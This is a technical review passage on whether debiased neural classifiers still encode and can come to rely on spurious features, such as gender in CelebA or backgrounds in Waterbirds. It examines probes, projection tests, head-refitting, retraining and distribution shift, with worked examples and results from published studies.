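Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, trained the language model RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from short biographies, then probed it for gender on data with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. They compared ordinary training with three changes to the training data. Subsampling and oversampling equalised the numbers of men and women in each occupation, and scrubbing deleted names and gendered words.

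To measure bias in the predictions, they calculated how much more often the network recognised women than men in each occupation, and correlated this gap with the share of women in the occupation.

| Network | Compression of gender | Correlation of the gap with share of women |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 5.61 | – |
| Pretrained only | 10.12 | – |
| Ordinary training | 4.12 | 0.76 |
| Oversampling | 8.52 | 0.73 |
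| Subsampling | 3.57 | 0.32 |
| Scrubbing | 1.70 | 0.70 |

Subsampling reduced the bias in the predictions most, but gender was almost as easy to extract as after ordinary training, and the difference was not statistically significant. Scrubbing had the reverse effect. The network with random weights had a higher compression than the ordinarily trained one, so a compression of 4 or 5 does not by itself mean that the network learned anything about gender.

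In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) report a more consistent pattern. The harder they pushed language models towards unbiased predictions, the more easily a probe could extract the bias. Orgad and colleagues note that this earlier work examined accidental cues in datasets instead of social attributes, and they leave open why the results differ.

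### Why a failed probe does not show absence

The exact condition for a linear probe to fail is that the average feature vectors for water and land are equal. When the probe's weights v are zero, the slope of the loss with respect to v is proportional to the difference between these averages. If the averages are equal, the slope is zero. Because the loss is convex, zero weights are then the best weights, and the probe does no better than the majority rate.

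A representation can encode the background perfectly even if each unit has the same average on land and on water. Suppose two units output a and b, which are independent and equally likely to be −1 or +1, and the background is their product, s = a·b. Both units average zero on each background, so the linear probe fails, but a probe that multiplies a and b recovers the background every time. A linear head fitted to labels that mostly agree with s would also give both units zero weight. But further training of the extractor could convert the product into a single unit that the head can use.

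More flexible probes tend to be more accurate, but their success is weaker evidence about the representation. When Hewitt and Liang had probes predict which word in a sentence each word depends on, adding a hidden layer raised accuracy from 89.0% to 92.3%. The larger probe also reached 93.0% accuracy on a control task with randomly assigned answers. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends reporting a probe's accuracy and complexity together, since a researcher can easily improve one by making the other worse.

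Researchers disagree about how much it means when a probe fails to find a feature. Ravichander and colleagues say that a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, go further and say that a model cannot use information if a probe for it does no better than chance. This holds only if the probe can detect every form of the information that later layers can use. A probe fitted to too few images, with too strong a regularization penalty, or at the wrong layer can also miss a feature that is present.

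### Centroid alignment

Some auditors summarise the geometry of the features without training a probe. Deng and colleagues compute one such score from centroids, which are average feature vectors. They take the line between the centroids for the two values of the spurious feature and measure how closely the class centroids line up along it. With two classes, the score is

cos²(μ(waterbird) − μ(landbird), μ(water) − μ(land))

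apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. It runs from 0 to 1, and a high value might seem to show that the network has confused the bird with its background.

It can also reflect nothing more than which birds appear on which background. Suppose again that the features encode only the bird. In the Waterbirds training set, waterbirds make up 85% of the images with water and 2% of those with land. Therefore

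μ(water) − μ(land) ≈ 0.84·(μ(waterbird) − μ(landbird))

When the features don't encode the background, the two differences point in the same direction and the score is 1, its maximum. If the features encode the background as strongly as the bird, in a separate unit, the score is 0.98 on the same images and 0, its minimum, on group-balanced images.

Deng and colleagues give this explanation themselves and say that a high score does not establish that a network encodes or uses the spurious feature. On Waterbirds, they measured scores of 0.36 after ERM, 0.33 after group DRO, 0.06 after JTT and 0.65 after LfF. Without a balanced version of the score, these differences cannot be used to rank the methods by how much background information their features contain.

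The within-class distance D from the section on group-robust training avoids this problem, but even a D near zero does not prove that the spurious feature is absent. When Deng and colleagues added their penalty to group DRO on CelebA, D fell from 0.074 to 0.000, yet the gender probe's accuracy stayed well above the majority rate. A probe can easily detect a small difference between averages if the features vary little in that direction.

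### Removing a direction and watching the head

Probes and centroids describe the features, whereas an intervention tests what the head does with them. If u is a unit vector that represents the background, projection removes that component from every feature vector:

h′ = h − (h·u)·u

Removing the component of a representation h along a unit vector u changes the score of a fixed linear head with weights w by −(h·u)(w·u). If w·u is zero, the score does not change, however well a probe can predict the background from h·u. If w·u is not zero, the score depends on h·u, but concluding that the head uses the background also requires that u represent the background and nothing else.

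Elazar and colleagues applied this test to BERT, a language model. They fitted a linear probe for a grammatical property, projected out the directions it used, and repeated this with new probes until none was more than one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy (majority rate) | Directions removed | BERT's word accuracy before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
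|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could predict where phrases start, but removing that information did no harm. Across six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and damage was about 0.09, though six properties are too few to detect anything but a strong relationship. The result for phrases also depends on the setting. When the target word was hidden, removing the information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%.

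The random control matters most for grammatical relations. Accuracy fell by 87 points when Elazar and colleagues removed this information from BERT's representations, and they conclude that BERT uses it. However, they had removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing as many random directions lowered accuracy nearly as much. The evidence for part of speech is much better, since the random control there lowered accuracy by less than five points.

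### When the direction also carries the label

Random directions do not control for correlated features. Kumar and colleagues tested how much this matters on classifiers that had no reason to use the spurious feature, because it took a single value in their training data. Removing the feature should not reduce such a classifier's accuracy. But when they applied the repeated projections using data in which the feature correlated with the label, accuracy on the contradiction task fell to chance at every level of correlation they tried. It fell below 60% on two tasks with tweets. An auditor would have wrongly concluded that the classifiers relied on the feature.

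Projection even made one of these classifiers start to use the spurious feature. The classifier detected number words, and the feature was sentence length, which Kumar and colleagues could change directly. When length and label agreed in 80% of the data, changing the length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points by the time accuracy began to fall, which was more than before the projections.

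The four-image example shows how this happens. Consider a head that uses only the bird feature and is always right. The max-margin probe's direction is (1, 1)/√2, and projecting it out replaces the bird feature with

(bird − background)/2

The head now gives both images with faint backgrounds a score of 0, so it cannot classify them. It still classifies the other two correctly, but its scores now depend on the background. If 95% of the images had faint backgrounds and were classified by random guessing, accuracy would fall from 100% to about 52%.

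Deng and colleagues project out a single direction, the line between the pooled centroids for the two values of the spurious feature, and compare the resulting change in accuracy between images grouped by that feature. On CelebA, the two changes differed by 55.5 points for JTT. They caution that this is an absolute difference, so it does not show whether the removed component had been helping or hurting either group. The pooled direction can also have the same problem as their alignment score. If the features encoded only the bird, the "background" direction would be the bird direction, and projecting it out would leave the head no information for classifying the bird.

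Estimating the direction within each class is safer. In the four-image example, the difference between water and land backgrounds is (4, 0) for both waterbirds and landbirds. This direction lies along the background feature alone, so projecting it out does not affect the bird-only head.

Recent work on language models likewise suggests choosing directions by the effects of intervening on them. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that probes fitted without a penalty tend to find directions that fail intervention tests. Probes with a squared penalty on their weights came close to directions fitted directly to the intervention results. The paper recommends using interventions to set the penalty's strength.

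*Decodability is Not Causality* splits a model's activations into many smaller features and ranks them both by their weight in a probe and by how strongly the model's answer responds to them. Many features with large probe weights had little influence on behaviour when changed, but a subset affected both the probe and the answer. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), probes on all the features were almost perfect at every layer of two models. Changing a single direction had the intended effect in one model, but changing one or several directions had no selective effect in the other.

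A within-class direction can still carry information about the label if the label is coarse. Suppose the blond men in CelebA have darker hair on average than the blond women. The difference between their average features would then include hair colour as well as gender. Projecting out that difference could change the predictions of a head that uses only hair colour. Balancing the groups would not prevent this, because the men's hair would still be darker on average.

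## Can further training bring the reliance back?

An auditor who knows that a debiased network still encodes a spurious feature can find out whether a later head would use it by training such a head. The head-refit test has four steps:

1. Freeze the extractor of the debiased network and discard its head.
2. Run training images that still have the spurious correlation through the extractor.
3. Train a new head on the resulting feature vectors by ERM, without balancing the groups.
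4. Measure the new head's accuracy in each group on test images.

This is DFR with biased data in place of balanced data.

In the two-feature model, refitting the debiased head on data in which the spurious feature s agrees with the label 95% of the time restores the weight of 2.94 on s. Accuracy in the minority groups then falls from 90% to 0%. Average accuracy on data like the training data rises from 90% to 95%, so the new head would look better to someone who checked only the average. If the extractor had output c alone, accuracy would have stayed at 90% in every group.

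The test doesn't involve the old head, so it measures only what the extractor makes available to someone who trains on biased data.

### Group DRO, DFR and JTT on CelebA

Deng and colleagues ran this test on the CelebA networks they had probed for gender. They also fitted balanced heads to the same extractors. In a separate experiment, they trained all layers of the networks, including the heads, by ERM on the original biased data for another 30 epochs after the original 50. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over three seeds.

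| Training method | Own head | New head, balanced data | New head, biased data | Whole network, 30 more epochs on biased data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 43.9% | 83.3% | 40.0% | 40.9% |
| LfF | 58.7% | 80.2% | 44.8% | 46.9% |
| DebiAN | 64.4% | 80.0% | 45.4% | 43.7% |
| DFR | 80.6% | 80.2% | 42.2% | 43.7% |
| JTT | 81.1% | 81.3% | 36.5% | 42.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 81.3% | 40.7% | 42.6% |

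With a new head trained on biased data, group DRO's advantage over ERM shrinks from 42 points to 0.7, less than the variation between seeds. DFR's extractor also comes from ERM training, so the gap between its 42.2% and ERM's 40.0% roughly indicates how large a difference between methods can be ignored. JTT's extractor did slightly worse than ERM's.

The balanced heads all scored between 80% and 84%, so every extractor contained enough information about hair colour to classify most blond men correctly. The low scores with biased data therefore don't come from a missing core feature. Deng and colleagues warn against attributing the gap of about 40 points to the correlation alone, because they fitted the two kinds of head with different optimisers and on different images.

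Continued training brought group DRO, DFR and JTT to within three points of ERM, but part of the drop may come from how the checkpoints were chosen. The starting checkpoints were those with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, while the final ones were taken wherever training stopped. ERM itself lost three points this way, with no change in its objective. The loss could be larger for group DRO, since the CelebA networks of Izmailov and colleagues lost 24 points after their best checkpoint while still training with group DRO. A good control would be 30 more epochs of group DRO from the same checkpoint. Without it, the experiment shows that the debiasing did not last through ordinary training, but not how much of the loss the biased data caused.

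### How quickly a faint feature returns

Refitting the head and training the whole network can have different results if the extractor encodes the feature only weakly. In the two-feature model, suppose the extractor again outputs (c, k·s) and the head starts with the debiased weights, 2.20 on c and 0 on k·s.

On the biased data, the loss initially falls by 0.162 for each unit of total weight on s. This rate is the average probability the model gives the wrong label multiplied by the average of y·s. The model gives the wrong label a probability of 0.1 when c agrees with the label and 0.9 when it does not, so the first average is 0.9·0.1 + 0.1·0.9 = 0.18. The second is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9.

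If b is the head's weight on k·s and η is the learning rate, each step adds about η·0.162·k to b. If the extractor is also training, each step also adds η·0.162·b to k. The table shows roughly how many steps the total weight k·b takes to reach 1 when η = 0.1. The true numbers are somewhat higher because the slope, treated here as constant, shrinks as the weight grows.

| Starting strength k | Steps, training the head only | Steps, training head and extractor |
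|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 45 |
| 0.1 | 6,200 | 190 |
| 0.01 | 620,000 | 330 |

If only the head trains, a feature that is a hundred times fainter takes ten thousand times as long to return. It takes only about seven times as long if both parts train, because b and k then increase each other and grow exponentially. A network could therefore pass a short head-refit test and still start relying on the spurious feature again soon after someone resumes training the whole network.

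An auditor can avoid this by training the new head until its loss stops falling, or by first rescaling every feature to the same standard deviation, as DFR does. In real networks, though, rescaling a faint feature also amplifies any noise that hides it.

### Would any head trained on biased data fail?

A low score after refitting is not enough to show that the extractor encodes the spurious feature. Suppose an extractor outputs only a cue for hair colour, c, which is right 80% of the time for either label, and suppose that 15% of the training images show blond people, as in CelebA. The new head's log-odds for "blond" are then

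ln(0.15/0.85) + c·ln 4 = −1.73 ± 1.39

This is negative for both values of c, so the head always predicts "not blond". Worst-group accuracy is therefore 0%, even though the extractor encodes no information about gender.

Comparing groups with the same label helps show whether the head uses gender. In this example it fails on blond women as badly as on blond men, while a head that used gender would do much better on the women. But a gap between the two groups wouldn't prove that a head uses gender, because blond men may also have darker hair or be harder to classify for some other reason. The auditor therefore also needs to train a new head, in the same way and on the same biased data, on a reference extractor that encodes gender less.

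*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* builds this comparison into its measurements. Write E(head, extractor) for the error rate on test images without the correlation, with "biased" or "clean" for the data that each part was trained on. The total damage from biased data then splits into two parts:

E(biased, biased) − E(clean, clean) = [E(biased, biased) − E(biased, clean)] + [E(biased, clean) − E(clean, clean)]

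The first bracket compares two extractors whose heads were both trained on biased data, so it measures the extractor's contribution, which the paper calls spurious feature encoding. The second bracket keeps the clean extractor and changes only the head's training data. To audit a debiased network, one would replace the biased extractor in the first bracket with the debiased one.

Small differences in training can change which features a network learns, so the networks in the paper are trained side by side, from the same starting weights and on matching batches. On Waterbirds, a clean batch has random backgrounds, and its biased version replaces most of them with the background that fits the bird. Across four architectures and three datasets, no single block of layers accounted for the whole effect, though early layers contributed most to encoding the spurious feature.

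The result of the comparison depends on which clean network is used as the reference. In the two-feature model, on test data where s is random, the biased network is wrong 50% of the time and the clean one 10%. If pretraining has left s in the clean extractor, a biased head fitted to it is also wrong 50% of the time. The first bracket is then 0 and the second is 40 points, so the extractor appears to contribute none of the extra error. If the clean extractor outputs only c, the first bracket is 40 points and the second is 0. A network trained on balanced backgrounds may still encode the background because of its pretraining, so an auditor who uses one as a reference learns only whether the debiased extractor is worse than a clean one, not whether the feature is gone.

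For CelebA, ERM provides only a low reference point, since its extractor encodes gender as well as any of the others. Matching it shows that group DRO gave no protection, but not what a biased head could have scored on better features. Deng and colleagues trained an extractor with group DRO and an added penalty that reached 64.1%, which shows that 40% was avoidable. However, a DFR extractor trained with the same penalty reached only 44.4%, even though a probe recovered less gender information from it. The score after refitting evidently depends on more than how much gender the features encode.

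### An earlier case in text

Orgad and colleagues had already found that reliance can return in language models. They froze all of their RoBERTa occupation classifiers except the classification layer, which they retrained on the original data. In that data, for example, only 15% of software engineers are women.

The bias measure is again the correlation between the share of women in an occupation and the gap between women's and men's true-positive rates. For the network trained on subsampled data, retraining the classification layer raised this correlation from 0.32 to 0.70. Overall accuracy fell slightly, from 86.1% to 85.3%.

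They wanted to know whether one could have predicted this from the features. They measured extractability by the compression described in the previous section, which is higher when a probe can transmit people's gender in fewer bits. The table also includes a second measure of bias, the absolute gap between women's and men's false-positive rates, summed over occupations.

| Training data | Compression of gender | True-positive correlation, before → after retraining | False-positive gaps, before → after retraining |
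|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 → 0.78 | 0.075 → 0.073 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 → 0.81 | 0.085 → 0.068 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 → 0.70 | 0.030 → 0.081 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.057 → 0.059 |

Compression predicted fairly well how biased the networks were after retraining. The oversampled network had the highest compression and ended with the highest correlation. The summed true-positive gaps after retraining followed exactly the same order as compression, at 2.59 for oversampling, 2.48 for the original data, 2.16 for subsampling and 1.99 for scrubbing. Across individual networks, compression accounted for 5% of the variation in this sum before retraining and 45% afterwards. The increase makes sense because, after retraining, all the heads have seen the same data and only the extractors differ.

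Compression was a poor guide to false-positive gaps. The subsampled network ended with the largest gaps despite its fairly low compression, and the share of variation that compression explained fell from 35% to 5%. The relationships were also weaker when Orgad and colleagues repeated the experiment with another language model, DeBERTa.

They also say that compression predicts how much bias returns. The table doesn't support this for the true-positive correlation, which rose by 0.38 in the subsampled network and by only 0.08 in the oversampled one. The amount that returns depends on how much the old head had suppressed, and compression contains no information about the old head.

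The scrubbed network comes closest to a reference extractor, because its training data contained no names or gendered words. A probe could still recover gender from it 68.8% of the time, compared with 90.7% without scrubbing. After retraining, the scrubbed network's correlation was 0.71, about the same as the subsampled network's 0.70. Retraining on the original data may therefore produce a correlation of about 0.7 with any extractor of this kind, so the subsampled network's rise from 0.32 is weak evidence that its extractor was unusually biased.

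Another of their experiments supports this reading. They left the pretrained RoBERTa unchanged and trained only a classification layer. The correlation was 0.84 when they trained the layer on the original data and 0.16 when they used subsampled data. Since the features were identical, the difference came entirely from the layer's training data.

Debiasing lasted better on coreference resolution, the task of finding which noun a pronoun refers to. Orgad and colleagues added gender-swapped copies of the training examples and, in one version, also removed names. They then measured how much better each network did on sentences that fit occupational stereotypes than on sentences that contradict them. Ordinary training gave a gap of 6.6 points. Swapping genders and removing names reduced it to 2.4, and it rose only to 2.9 when they retrained the classification layer on the original data. Compression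 was also lower in these networks than after ordinary training, so in this case it was an accurate indicator of whether the bias would return. Changing the data can therefore alter the extractor lastingly, though it did not do so for gender in CelebA.

### A new head for another task

People often reuse a feature extractor for tasks other than the one it was trained for. Someone may download it, replace the head and train for a new task. The spurious feature may then affect predictions on that task, for which nobody has debiased the model.

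Deng and colleagues tested this by training new heads to predict "smiling" on their frozen hair-colour extractors. Worst-group accuracy was 74.0% with group DRO's extractor and 74.2% with ERM's, while DFR, JTT, LfF and DebiAN were between 71% and 73%. Debiasing for hair colour therefore gave no advantage on the new task. The gap between the best and worst groups was 13.1 points with JTT, compared with 10.4 with ERM.

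Most other work on reuse starts from a network that was never debiased. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain with a linear model why a bias can outlast training on new data. For an input x with label y and predicted probability p, the slope of the logistic loss with respect to the weights is

(p − y)·x

Suppose one number in x is 1 when a coloured patch is present and 0 when it is absent. If no image in the new dataset has a patch, that number is always 0, so the slope for its weight is always 0 and the weight does not change. Training on data that is free of the correlation can therefore leave the weight uncorrected.

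In one experiment, researchers created a spurious cue by adding a yellow square to some of the dog images in ImageNet. They trained a ResNet-18 on these data, adapted it to other datasets that had no squares, and measured how often adding a square made the network misclassify an image it had previously classified correctly. When only the head was retrained, the adapted networks were more sensitive to the square on every dataset than networks that had never seen it. The difference was smaller when all layers were retrained, and in that setting other architectures were more robust than ResNet-18.

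They then put squares on the new images at random, so that the data contradicted the cue. Training all layers removed the sensitivity, but training only the head did not remove it completely. A linear head could in principle ignore the square if the extractor represented it separately, so this result suggests that the extractor had mixed the square with other information.

Sensitivity to gender was harder to remove. Salman and colleagues trained networks to tell old faces from young ones, using CelebA images in which 80% of the old faces were men and 80% of the young ones were women. They then retrained these networks on new faces, with gender balanced within each age group, and compared them with networks whose original data had also been balanced. The networks first trained on the biased data remained more sensitive to gender, whether the retraining changed only the head or the whole network.

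Wang and Russakovsky are more optimistic in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023). They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch to classify gender, so its features must have encoded gender strongly, and trained three control networks to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all layers of each network on 1,024 images for each of 11 other CelebA attributes. To measure bias, they compared how often each network wrongly predicted the attribute for women and for men.

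The network pretrained on gender was more biased than the most biased control for four of the eleven attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes). Pretraining on gender mattered more when the attribute was more strongly correlated with gender in the new data and when the attribute was harder to see. It mattered less with more data, and the difference from the control disappeared at about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

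A fairly small change in the fine-tuning data also greatly reduced the bias. In one test, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes, and the false-positive rates for men and women differed by 46 percentage points. When Wang and Russakovsky raised the share of women to 30%, the difference fell to 27 points with no loss of performance, and at 40% it fell to 5 points with a small loss.

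They suggest that Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they froze layers. That could explain the result for the yellow square, but not for the faces, where the bias also survived when the whole network was trained. A more likely reason is that the age networks had learned to use gender for the same task on which they were later tested. The network pretrained on gender had learned to encode it, but not to treat it as evidence for bags under the eyes. For an auditor, the age networks represent models that used a feature for the task until recently, while the gender network represents models that encode a feature but have never used it for the task.

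The evidence from language models is mixed too. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) found that a correction developed on one variant of a model also worked on others, and concluded that biased representations form during pretraining and persist through fine-tuning. *SWiFT* (2025), which tests ways of fine-tuning already biased classifiers, found that training all layers on balanced data gave inconsistent results. Balanced data alone may therefore fail to undo a reliance that has come back.

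### Retraining in practice

Three ordinary events resemble these experiments. One is periodic retraining, in which a classifier's owner keeps training it on newly collected data. If the new data have the old correlation and nobody balances them, retraining repeats the conditions of the continued-training experiment.

*Time to Fake It* (2026) followed deepfake detectors as they were updated on a sequence of datasets and found that their fairness on the earlier datasets had often deteriorated by the end. Routine updates can therefore widen a gap between groups, but the study doesn't show that a dormant feature is the cause. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) found that demographic disparities also grew in language models trained repeatedly on synthetic text, most strongly when the text was their own output. The usual measures of language modelling stayed fairly stable or improved, so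 routine monitoring could miss the change.

Local fine-tuning can also bring the reliance back. A hospital might adapt a skin-lesion classifier to its own photographs by fitting a new head, which is the head-refit test with local data in place of the original training set. The outcome depends on how strongly the spurious feature correlates with the label in those photographs. In the two-feature model, a local correlation of 80% would leave accuracy at 90% in every group, while one of 95% would reduce it to 0% in the minority groups. The original developer can't know the local correlation in advance, so refitting the head on the original biased data can stress-test the classifier but can't predict the outcome at a particular hospital.

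The remaining case is training a new head for a new task, as in the smiling experiment. The developer's group labels may help little there, because the new task has different groups.

This matters only for a classifier that will be retrained. For those, *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) recommends debiasing the data at every later stage of fine-tuning. It also recommends comparing the pretrained model, one fine-tuned on the original data and one fine-tuned on the debiased data, which would separate the effect of debiasing from that of fine-tuning. Where balancing all the new data is impractical, the owner could keep a small group-balanced set and refit the head on it after each update. In the CelebA experiments, heads fitted on balanced data reached 83% even on extractors trained only with ERM, so refitting would probably recover most of what an update had lost.

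## Can a change in the inputs expose the feature's influence without retraining?

A classifier's inputs can change even if nobody retrains it. For example, a hospital may buy a new scanner, or a dirty lens may blur the photographs. Such a change may bring the spurious feature back into the predictions, depending on whether debiasing ended the classifier's use of the feature or only reduced it.

### Residual use when the core signal fades

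If changing the feature never changes a fixed model's output, whatever the rest of the input looks like, then no change in the inputs can make the model rely on it. The feature may still be present in the representations, but only further training could make the model use it. If the model still uses the feature to some extent, new inputs can make the feature decide the output.

In the two-feature model, the head fitted to data in which s agrees with the label 80% of the time computes

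z = 2.20·c + 1.39·s

The model is 90% accurate in every group, because c outweighs s. Suppose blur halves the core feature c and leaves s unchanged. Then c contributes only 1.10, so s decides the sign, and the model gets every example with s ≠ y wrong. The balanced head computes 1.10·c on the same inputs and is still 90% accurate in every group, although its confidence drops from 90% to 75%.

In general, if a fraction m of the core signal remains and s has weight b, s determines the prediction when m is below b/2.20.

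| Share of head's data with s = y | Weight on s | Core strength below which s decides | Accuracy where s ≠ y, full core | Half core | A tenth of the core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.39 | 63% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 39% | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 18% | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| 50% | 0 | never | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Someone who monitors only average accuracy could miss the failure. If s still agrees with the label in 95% of the incoming data, halving the core signal raises the 80% head's average accuracy from 90% to 95%, because the head now follows s.

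Changing only the correlation between s and the label is a weaker test. The images within each group stay the same, so each group's accuracy does too, and average accuracy can't fall below the worst group's. The 80% head therefore scores 90% at any correlation. But its ranking of examples changes, with an AUROC of 0.99 when s always agrees with the label and 0.81 when s always disagrees, while the balanced head's AUROC stays at 0.90. *When Prompts Interact* (2026) uses a measure of this kind, averaging the area under the precision-recall curve over a range of test-time correlations.

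### Networks that respond only to unfamiliar inputs

A linear head on fixed features gives s the same weight on every input, but in a deep network the background's effect on the features can depend on the rest of the image. For example, some units in skin-lesion models respond to the lesion when there is no patch in the image, and to the patch when there is one.

Suppose one unit outputs s when the core signal is below three quarters of its usual strength and 0 otherwise, and the head gives this unit a weight of 1.39. On clear images the score is 2.20·c, so swapping the background changes neither the prediction nor the confidence. When the core signal is at half strength, the score is 1.10·c + 1.39·s, and the network fails just as the 80% head does. An auditor who had only clear images would wrongly conclude that the feature is dormant.

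Training the head on balanced clear images wouldn't correct this network. The unit outputs 0 on all of them, so its weight doesn't change, as with the absent patch in the previous section.

Such differences can arise by chance. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained networks that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The networks did equally well on ordinary held-out data but performed differently on stress tests, including in image recognition, medical imaging and language. One network passing a stress test is therefore weak evidence that another trained the same way would pass. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) adds that a network may also do well under one shift by accident.

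The divergence is not always large. In *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with real-world shifts, the standard deviation between runs averaged 2.6 percentage points on shifted data and 2.0 on ordinary test data. These averages exclude two datasets where the shifted score came from a small subpopulation. The collection provides several training domains and a shifted validation set for choosing models, which may have kept the variation low.

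### Several spurious features at once

Real images usually contain more than one spurious feature, and debiasing against one can make a network fail more often on another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built the UrbanCars dataset to study this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. Each image shows a car on an urban or country background with another object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training set, the background and the object each match the car's class 95% of the time, independently of each other.

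Li and colleagues trained networks with labels for the background, the object or both. They report how far accuracy falls below its average on data like the training set. The table converts those drops into accuracies.

| Labels used | Method | Background mismatched | Object mismatched | Both mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ERM | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Background | Group DRO | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
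| Background | Subsampling | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Background | DFR | 87.6% | 83.8% | 38.5% |
| Object | Group DRO | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Object | Subsampling | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| Object | DFR | 78.3% | 88.8% | 32.5% |
| Both | Group DRO | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| Both | Subsampling | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| Both | DFR | 79.0% | 82.8% | 44.5% |

When given labels for only one feature, all three methods lowered accuracy on images where only the other feature was mismatched. Labels for both features helped more, but balancing all the groups by subsampling kept only 1% of the images, and average accuracy fell to 71.1%.

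Li and colleagues conclude that mitigating one shortcut amplifies reliance on another. But accuracy can fall in this way without the network giving the other feature any more weight. Add a second spurious feature to the small model, so that ERM gives

z = 2.20·c + 2.94·s₁ + 2.94·s₂

where s₁ is the background and s₂ the object. If only the object is mismatched, the two spurious features cancel and c decides, so accuracy is 90%. Balancing the background removes s₁ from the score. The object now outvotes the car, and accuracy drops to 0%, although the weight on s₂ is still 2.94. The matching background had been compensating for the mismatched object.

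The subsampling results fit this explanation. When subsampling used background labels, accuracy on images with a mismatched object was about 56% whether or not the background matched. Under ERM, a matching background raised this accuracy from 28% to 86%. Reliance on the object may have grown too, since this version of subsampling discards about 90% of the images and could have left the network worse at recognising cars. The accuracies don't separate the two effects.

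Alavi (2026) showed in *Peel, Don't Whack* that, for linear models, making one more spurious feature random in the training data never lowers worst-group accuracy, but it can lower accuracy in groups where that feature had been helping. The UrbanCars results are consistent with this, since the lowest accuracy in every debiased row is above ERM's 28.4%.

Alavi also tested the rule on a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second spurious feature. Randomising only the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy on images where only the watermark was mismatched fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. In an experiment on cats and dogs with four added cues, the measured amount each cue had helped on individual images predicted the size of the changes fairly well (a correlation of 0.85). These results favour lost compensation over increased reliance, at least in these networks.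 The paper is a single-author preprint whose theory and experiments relied heavily on AI tools, so an independent replication would be useful.

The evidence from ImageNet is weaker. Many of its training photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark, and networks learn to associate the watermark with the class. Li and colleagues found that adding a watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 30 percentage points with an ordinary last layer and by 36 with one retrained on images with altered textures. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the six-point difference is three images.

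Debiasing can fail almost completely when classes and backgrounds are combined in harder ways. On Spawrious, a benchmark of dog breeds against different backgrounds, Alavi measured worst-group accuracies of 80.1% for group DRO and 71.9% for DFR when each breed was paired with one background. When sets of breeds were paired with sets of backgrounds, the accuracies were 40.2% and 44.1%, not far above ERM's 34.1%. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports that most standard methods failed almost completely on a similar task with four types of vehicle in four settings. These results show how well the methods work on each task, but not whether a feature regains influence in a fixed network, because separate networks were trained for each task.

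### Chest X-rays at new hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested fixed networks on data from new hospitals. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston, each to recognise one of three conditions or the absence of any finding. For each network, they also chose one demographic attribute to debias against: age, race, sex, or sex and race combined.

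Yang and colleagues compared empirical risk minimization (ERM) with resampling, group DRO, weight averaging and two adversarial methods, DANN and CDANN. The adversarial methods train the extractor so that a second network cannot predict a patient's demographic group from the features. Yang and colleagues measured how strongly the features encoded demographic group by the AUROC of a linear probe. They measured unfairness by comparing how often the networks missed disease in two groups, such as patients aged 18–40 and 80–100.

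On the Boston data, ERM networks had gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. Debiasing methods, including group DRO and DANN, could close much of the gap with little loss of overall AUROC. But a small gap in Boston did not reliably predict a small gap elsewhere. Across 16 combinations of task and attribute, the correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was negative in five and positive but below 0.5 in three more. It was 0.98 for effusion (fluid around the lungs) and age, but −0.50 for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and sex combined with race.

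One example went the other way, from Stanford to Boston. At Stanford, an ERM network wrongly reported no finding almost equally often for women and men. In Boston, this error became 3.9 points more common for women and 0.8 points more common for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps on the Boston data, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 in the five cases that Yang and colleagues highlight. Among networks with acceptable overall performance, choosing the one whose features predicted the attribute least accurately gave a smaller average gap at new hospitals than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston, across 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute. Among the training methods, DANN had the smallest average gap at new hospitals.

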